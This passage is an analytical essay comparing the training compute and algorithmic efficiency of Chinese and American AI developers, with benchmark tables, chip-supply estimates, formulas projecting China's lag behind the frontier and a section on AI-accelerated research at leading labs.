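Nemotron 3 Ultra: 6 × (55 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

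Inkling: 6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). This brought the model's total training compute to about 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Nvidia tested its base model alongside three Chinese models and one from the French company Mistral. The table below includes two of the Chinese models. DeepSeek's tests of V4-Pro can be added to the comparison because Nvidia and DeepSeek both tested V3.2 and got similar scores.

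| Base model | Tested by | Pre-training FLOP | MMLU-Pro | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | at least 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 65.5 | 60.5 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (experimental version) | Nvidia | at least 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 63.3 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| Kimi K2 | Nvidia | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 69.2 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 73.5 | 64.5 | 76.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 79.1 | 82.0 | 83.8 |

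On these tests, Nvidia's Nemotron beat V4-Pro by a wide margin with about two-thirds as much compute. Some of the difference probably comes from training text that resembles the tests. Nvidia generated questions and answers modelled on the training portions of many public benchmarks. In an experiment on another model, adding such text raised the GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9 but the MMLU-Pro score only from 64.8 to 66.6. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, Nemotron scored lowest of the five models Nvidia tested.

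Among finished models, the Chinese ones do better. The scores below come from Thinking Machines, which compiled them in July 2026.

| | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 41 billion | 55 billion | 33 billion | 49 billion |
| Pre-training FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 29.7 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 35.9 |
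| GPQA Diamond | 87.2 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 54.3 | 46.4 | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 63.8 | 56.4 | 51.3 | 64.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1,233 | 1,164 | 1,009 | 1,307 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 43.9 | 32.4 | 36.9 | 57.0 |

V4-Pro came out three months before Inkling, used slightly less compute and scored higher on all six tests, though some of the margins are tiny. Inkling used about 1.9× as much compute as K2.5 and came out about five months later. At the historical rate of 3× a year, efficiency should improve by about 1.6× in five months. If the two models were equally good, Inkling would therefore be about 3× (1.9 × 1.6) less efficient than the trend from K2.5 predicts. The real gap is smaller because Inkling is clearly better at agent tasks.

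This is moderate evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot are more efficient than American developers of open-weight models. It is weakened by the fact that Inkling was Thinking Machines' first model, it also learned from audio and video, and the company was aiming for a model customers could adapt rather than the highest scores. Raschka cautions that several scores come from outside reports and that Thinking Machines used its own software for Inkling's Terminal-Bench result. The compute figures also leave out post-training, which might explain much of the difference.

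Nvidia focused on reducing running costs. It reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra generates text 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with "on-par" accuracy. The accuracy claim is generous, since K2.6 leads Nemotron by 9 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 12 on SWE-bench Pro in Thinking Machines' table. Nvidia also ran its own model on its own software and the others on a different program, which may have added to the speed difference. Still, Western developers are making savings of this kind too.

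Nvidia has gone further than DeepSeek in low-precision training, too. It trained most of Nemotron 3 Ultra with 4-bit numbers, while DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for V3. When Nvidia switched parts of the run to 16 bits as a check, the average difference in training loss was under 0.4%. The run was less smooth than K2's. It became unstable twice, and Nvidia never found the cause of the second failure, which led it to stop at 20 trillion tokens.

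### What outsiders know about closed laboratories

Neither Nvidia nor Thinking Machines is among the leading American developers of closed models, so these comparisons don't show how efficient OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, offers limited evidence. OpenAI reported training it for about 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. DeepSeek had used 2.9 million for V3 and R1 together, on H800s, which do arithmetic equally fast. The OpenAI model scored about 80 on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5. OpenAI therefore got a better score with about 1.4× fewer chip-hours, six and a half months after R1, which is close to the historical trend. But gpt-oss-120b has only about 5 billion active parameters, and OpenAI could train it on the outputs of its own much stronger models.

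Only outside estimates are available for OpenAI's best models. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. The estimates discussed earlier are at most about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If both are right, OpenAI had a better model just over five months later, trained with up to 4.5 times less compute. Algorithmic efficiency gains of 3× a year would have reduced compute by only 1.6× over that period.

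Both figures are very uncertain, and GPT-4.5 may have been as poor a baseline for OpenAI as Llama was for DeepSeek-V3, so they don't show that OpenAI improves faster than DeepSeek or Moonshot. But OpenAI's case does show that a closed American lab can also make large gains while using less compute, and that developers have reasons other than a chip shortage to look for such gains.

Companies' own statements add little. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, has said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on research and efficiency. Chan agrees that efficiency is more central to Chinese laboratories' work, largely out of necessity. This explains why they try harder but doesn't show whether they get better results. Dario Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars is more informative, because it suggests that Anthropic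 was about as efficient as DeepSeek in 2024. However, nobody outside Anthropic can check that figure, and it covers only one model, which is now more than two years old.

Even some American developers of open models disclose little. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found Inkling's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and wrote that its documentation of training data contains "almost nothing of interest" (Willison 2026, *Inkling*). Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi team, by contrast, have released large amounts of training data with their models, something DeepSeek and Moonshot generally don't do.

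Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the closed laboratories' methods are better or worse than the best Chinese ones at a given date. For example, the earlier estimate that K3's methods were three to four times as efficient as the leader's depends on a guess about the leader's training compute.

Secrecy also makes it impossible to settle who had an idea first. Leading American laboratories were reportedly training in 8 bits before DeepSeek, and the same may be true of other methods that Chinese companies were the first to publish. Outsiders cannot tell how many Chinese methods the closed laboratories have adopted, so all the evidence of adoption above comes from companies that disclose what they use.

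Chinese developers' openness is an indirect reason to doubt that they have a large and lasting lead in methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read everything DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, test it with more compute and combine it with their own unpublished work, which Chinese developers can't see. Chinese developers could still be ahead in details they leave out of their reports, or for the months it takes a rival to test a published method and train a new model with it.

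## Whether better algorithms can offset less compute

A published method reduces the compute that both leaders and followers need. If a leader trains with 10 units of compute and a follower with 1, a method that doubles everyone's efficiency gives them 20 and 2 units of effective compute, and the follower still has a tenth of the leader's. An algorithmic improvement narrows this gap only if it raises the follower's efficiency by a larger factor than the leader's.

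Anson Ho applied this test in an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI. A lab with little compute can invent better methods faster than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs (distillation). Copying and distillation mainly help it catch up, while faster invention could also put it ahead.

### Inventing, copying and distilling

Ho doubts that laboratories with less compute invent faster. They can take risks on untested methods because they lose less when a run fails, but experiments need compute too, and the leading American companies can run more of them. He credits DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO to great research taste. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, including the transformer, scaling laws and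 reasoning models.

A developer that copies a leader's algorithms avoids much of the work of discovering them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structure, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. The leader would keep improving its models in the meantime, and it can copy the follower's methods too.

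Distillation is the clearest advantage for a developer that is behind, because a leader has less to learn from weaker models. But Ho doubts that it saves enough to close a tenfold gap in compute. He concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though he doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

Ho asks whether each route could make up for a tenfold difference, but none has to do so alone. If distillation is worth 3× to 5× and a temporary lead in methods is worth 2×, together they are worth 6× to 10×. That would nearly explain how Chinese developers stay close, although the two gains probably overlap. Relying on these gains would also make their position fragile, because American companies can restrict distillation and adopt published methods.

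### The argument from scarcity

A week before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* says K3 shook that confidence. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that export controls and the huge American investments in data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. She thinks scarcity forces laboratories to invent, as when Moonshot built its Mooncake software because it had too few chips, and that "a small lab with taste" can reduce the compute that a frontier model needs.

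Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, agreed that a talented small team had made up for much of the deficit. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so some of their apparent efficiency may come from compute that outsiders haven't counted. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought that distillation alone could not explain K3's results.

K3 is good evidence that a company with about 300 employees and limited compute can get close to the frontier, but weaker evidence that a shortage of compute speeds up invention. If it did, Chinese training recipes should improve faster than the field's historical rate of 3× a year. Moonshot reports a 2.5× improvement in a year for K3, and there is no sign that DeepSeek-V4 beat the historical rate either.

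Chip scarcity seems to have had more effect on running costs than on training costs. The largest savings in the Chinese releases come from processing long texts, where a chip shortage limits a company most. Somaia's claim covers only training, and she acknowledged that a small laboratory might be unable to afford to serve such a model.

### Gains that grow with compute

Efficiency gains may not help small and large developers equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models of various sizes in three designs: a modern transformer, an older-style transformer without four later improvements, and an LSTM. For each design, they fitted a curve relating prediction error to training compute.

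The curves for the two transformers were nearly parallel, so the later improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM's curve was shallower, so the modern transformer's compute saving over it grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly high prediction error to 29-fold at a lower one.

The researchers then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. They also calculated the gain from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. OpenAI's early scaling laws had recommended too little text for large models, and Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022. The estimated gains were:

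| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | Yes |
| More training text for large models | 3.7× | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | No |
| All together | about 3,360× | |

The two gains that grow with compute, 352× and 3.7×, account for 88% of the total 3,360× gain on a logarithmic scale. With about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20×. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute the most.

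The 88% figure depends on extrapolating very far from tiny models. The two changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25% either way. However, the researchers may not have found the best settings for large LSTMs, and their data stop in 2023, before reasoning models.

Chinese developers already use transformers and train on plenty of text, so they have both of these gains. The finding still matters to them because transformers made extra compute more valuable. In the researchers' extrapolation, transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold, so ten times as much compute makes the advantage about 2.2 times as large. A tenfold lead in compute is now worth as much as a lead of more than twentyfold would have been with LSTMs. Another change of this kind would again widen the gap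 between developers with more and less compute, even if they all adopted it at once.

The methods in the Chinese releases mostly don't give larger gains at larger scales. Muon's measured gain held steady or shrank in larger models, and a mixture of experts gives roughly the same 2× gain at every scale. Such gains help a small developer as much as a large one, but they are modest.

### What it costs to find a new method

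Barnett's results are more encouraging for developers with few chips. For each of the 36 innovations he found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, he added up the compute used in the original researchers' experiments and estimated the speed of their hardware. The experiments for the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. DeepSeek used 80,000 times as much compute to pre-train V3.

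About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation because they rearranged existing calculations without changing the result. Testing some of these, however, required many chips at once. Barnett infers that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in China.

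However, among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount required grew 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, a typical one will need 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do that in about 17 days at the speed they reached with V3, so the company could run a single experiment of this size, but not a long series of them.

Barnett also counts only the experiments in each published paper, so his totals leave out failed ideas and later work to check that a method holds up in large models. Company accounts give a better idea of the full cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock-market filings of MiniMax and Zhipu. They estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs from the models' FLOP, typical chip speeds and rental prices, then compared that cost with total research spending on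 compute.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

"Everything else" consists of experiments, synthetic data, and unreleased models. If followers could copy what works, they should need few experiments and use most of their compute for final runs. MiniMax's share for final runs is higher than OpenAI's, which fits that idea, but it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error ranges are wide.

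OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as each Chinese company on final training runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. The gap is therefore wider in research than in training, so comparing the compute used to train finished models understates the overall gap.

### Where the findings conflict

Barnett expects chip shortages to slow progress in methods only a little, while Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could slow it substantially. Part of the disagreement comes from how they count innovations. Barnett gives each one equal weight, so the transformer counts for no more than a minor change to the training schedule. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain, measured on a log scale, to the transformer alone.

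The transformer fits both findings, because it took little compute to invent and is useful mainly at large scale. A country with few chips could therefore keep inventing new methods at the usual rate but benefit less from them.

The main disagreement is over whether researchers can recognize a good idea from small tests. Barnett's figures suggest that they often can. But if a method's advantage appears only in large models, a small test will miss it, and a laboratory with little compute may discard the method. Small tests can also overstate a method's advantage, as they did with Muon.

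For the leading Chinese developers, which have thousands of chips, testing many ideas at scale is probably harder than finding them. Spending by MiniMax and Zhipu suggests that copying from frontier developers has not removed the cost of this testing.

### How much compute each side has

Estimates of the compute gap differ because they measure different things. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said at a Tsinghua University summit that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The previous sections' estimates for individual training runs are mostly between 7 and 16 times. Ho guessed in April that the overall gap had not changed much over time, which would explain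 why the lag had stayed roughly constant.

Chip production is far more unequal. Epoch AI compares Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia by converting each company's output into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total theoretical speed.

| Year and assumption | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, with all sources of memory | 0.88 million | 23 million | under 4% |
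| 2028, with Chinese-made memory only | about 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled memory as well | about 11 million | nearly 100 million | about 11% |
| 2030, with very fast growth in Chinese memory production | 12 to 18 million | no estimate | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, so by 2028 the slower speed of Huawei's chips will be a bigger part of the problem. Export controls keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia in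 chip performance until at least 2030.

Software adds to the difficulty. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (July 2025), Blablová and Rahman were somewhat more optimistic about Chinese hardware. They found that the best Western chip was about three times as fast as the best Chinese one, down from ten times in 2018, but they still expected China to be at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. The 2026 comparison puts the gap at nearly 7×, rising to about 17.5× in 2027. Much of the apparent reversal comes from measuring speed with 4-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which favors Nvidia's newest designs.

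Huawei's 1% understates Chinese laboratories' relative compute, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent its chips. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. At Epoch AI's price of about $40,000 for a current Nvidia chip, that would be 250,000 chips, or roughly a million H100 equivalents, which would match Huawei's entire output for 2026. Smugglers' markups and older chips would reduce the figure.

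### Projecting the lag

The earlier formula, ln(R/M)/ln g, gives the lag in years that these forecasts imply, reported here in months. R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, M is the efficiency of the follower's methods relative to the leader's, and g is the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows each year. The projections start from a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a lag of seven months, Epoch AI's average through 2025. As before, g is either 12 or 50.

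| Case | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 7 months | 7 months |
| Chips arrive: the follower has a fifth of the compute | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| The follower has a thirtieth of the compute | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| Access to American outputs closes: M falls to a third | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| A thirtieth of the compute and no American outputs | 17.6 | 13.7 |

If the leader's training compute grew fourfold a year and the follower's grew 2.3-fold, the leader's advantage would grow from 10 times the follower's compute to 30 times in two years. Because Huawei's chip output is nearly flat, Chinese developers would need imported or rented chips to sustain even 2.3-fold growth.

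Better methods could keep the lag from growing, but only if the follower's methods improved much faster than the leader's. If the leader's methods improve 3× a year, the follower's would have to improve 5.2× a year for two years to offset a threefold loss of relative compute. The follower would also have to prevent the leader from copying those improvements, or at least from copying them quickly. Nothing in the Chinese releases suggests that this is happening.

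The case without American outputs assumes that distillation is worth 3×, the low end of the range above, but even this may be too pessimistic. When g is 50, that assumption implies that Chinese methods without distillation would be only a third as efficient as the leader's, which is hard to reconcile with how well DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models compare with American open-weight ones. Developers would also keep the American outputs they had already collected.

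Several of these changes may be happening together. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how American measures in November 2026 targeted smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at once. Parekh puts the resulting American lead at nine months, up from three to six months. Nine months is also the upper end of Ahmed's range. In the formula, the lag grows from seven months to nine if the follower's relative effective compute falls by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.9. Nine months is therefore a cautious forecast if the measures work, and a lag of a year would not be surprising.

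### When AI speeds up the leaders' research

The projections above assume that the frontier keeps growing at a steady rate. Ho warned that leading companies could use their best models to speed up their own research, which would widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. There is now some evidence that this has begun.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3× to 3× (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. It tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and is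 confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The estimate falls to 1.4× when METR includes models from other companies, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. If that is right, the redactions make it harder for Chinese laboratories to copy the speed-up.

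Suppose the leader's progress becomes s times as fast while the follower continues at the old pace. If the lag was L₀ years at the start, then after t years it is

L = (L₀ + (s − 1)t)/s

once the follower has reached the level at which the leader's speed-up began. Starting from seven months, this gives:

| Leader's speed-up | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 8.4 months | 11.9 months |
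| 2× | 9.5 months | 15.5 months |
| 3× | 10.3 months | 18.3 months |

The lag in months understates how far the follower falls behind in progress. With a 2× speed-up, the 15.5-month lag after two years equals 31 months of progress at the old pace.

Chinese developers have not fallen behind in this way so far. Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind the frontier in November 2025. If Chinese progress had continued at its old pace while the frontier moved 1.4 to 2 times as fast, K3 would have been a little over seven months behind in July 2026, but it was only about five months behind. Either the speed-up at Anthropic is not typical of the frontier, or Chinese developers have also sped up, through their own AI tools, distillation or much larger training runs. K3's size probably explains much of the difference.

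*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, which is one possible source of future divergence. A model or a human expert proposed experiments on eight research problems, such as selecting pre-training text, and the same coding agent ran them with up to 40 hours on one H100. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.4). Frontier models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

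On that trend, a model five months behind the frontier would be about 3.2 times less efficient than the best one. It would also be worse than the best human experts, so a laboratory with only that model could reduce its disadvantage to 2.3× by relying on its researchers instead. If the trend continued until both models were better than the experts, the disadvantage would grow to 3.2×. This disadvantage would apply to experiments, which use most research compute and are where American companies already have their largest advantage.

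There are good reasons to think the real effect is smaller. The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the tasks more like real research by withholding the scoring method, the efficiency of two models fell by half or slightly more. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new idea, though none of the human ones did either. The tasks are also far smaller than experiments at a leading laboratory.

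They calculate that algorithmic progress could become self-sustaining in a fully automated laboratory, but call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. If progress became self-sustaining at one American company first, the lag formula would be of little use, because it assumes constant growth.

### What would prove the forecasts wrong

Ho expects that the gap between American and Chinese AI won't narrow much over the next two or three years, but he is less certain about the longer run. He quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu, who said the gap may be widening. Tang Jie's view carries some weight because he runs one of the companies trying to catch up, though he also has a reason to argue for more chips. These forecasts and the others above are loosely worded, but each is specific enough that evidence could count against it.

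| Forecast | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ho: a tenfold compute gap is too large to make up | A Chinese model leads on broad tests after training with about a tenth of the leader's compute | K3 was about five months behind |
| SemiAnalysis: Chinese laboratories are too short of compute to reach the frontier | A Chinese model ranks first on broad tests, including secret ones | K3 came close on some public tests but not on hacking or the hardest mathematics |
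| Tang Jie: the gap may be widening | Chinese models gain on the frontier in capability, not just in months | The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 3 points in May 2024 and 5 when K3 came out |
| Somaia: a small laboratory with good judgement can make up for less compute | The lag grows as the compute gap widens, even though Chinese research remains strong | K3 supports the claim, but the compute gap may not have widened much before its release |
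| Barnett: chip controls are unlikely to slow progress in methods | Chinese training recipes improve well below the historical rate after chip supplies tighten | Moonshot's reported 2.5× a year is only slightly below it |
| Blablová and Rahman: China will be well behind in compute until at least 2030 | The United States relaxes its controls, or Chinese companies solve their manufacturing and software problems unusually fast | Epoch AI's 2026 forecast agrees with them |

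SemiAnalysis and Somaia disagree less than their statements suggest, because a laboratory can get within five months of the frontier through good research and still be unable to reach it. They disagree about what happens when compute becomes scarcer. K3 can't settle that, because Moonshot trained it before the November restrictions. Chinese models released in early 2027 may not settle it either, since their developers will have obtained many of the chips and American model outputs they used before the restrictions.
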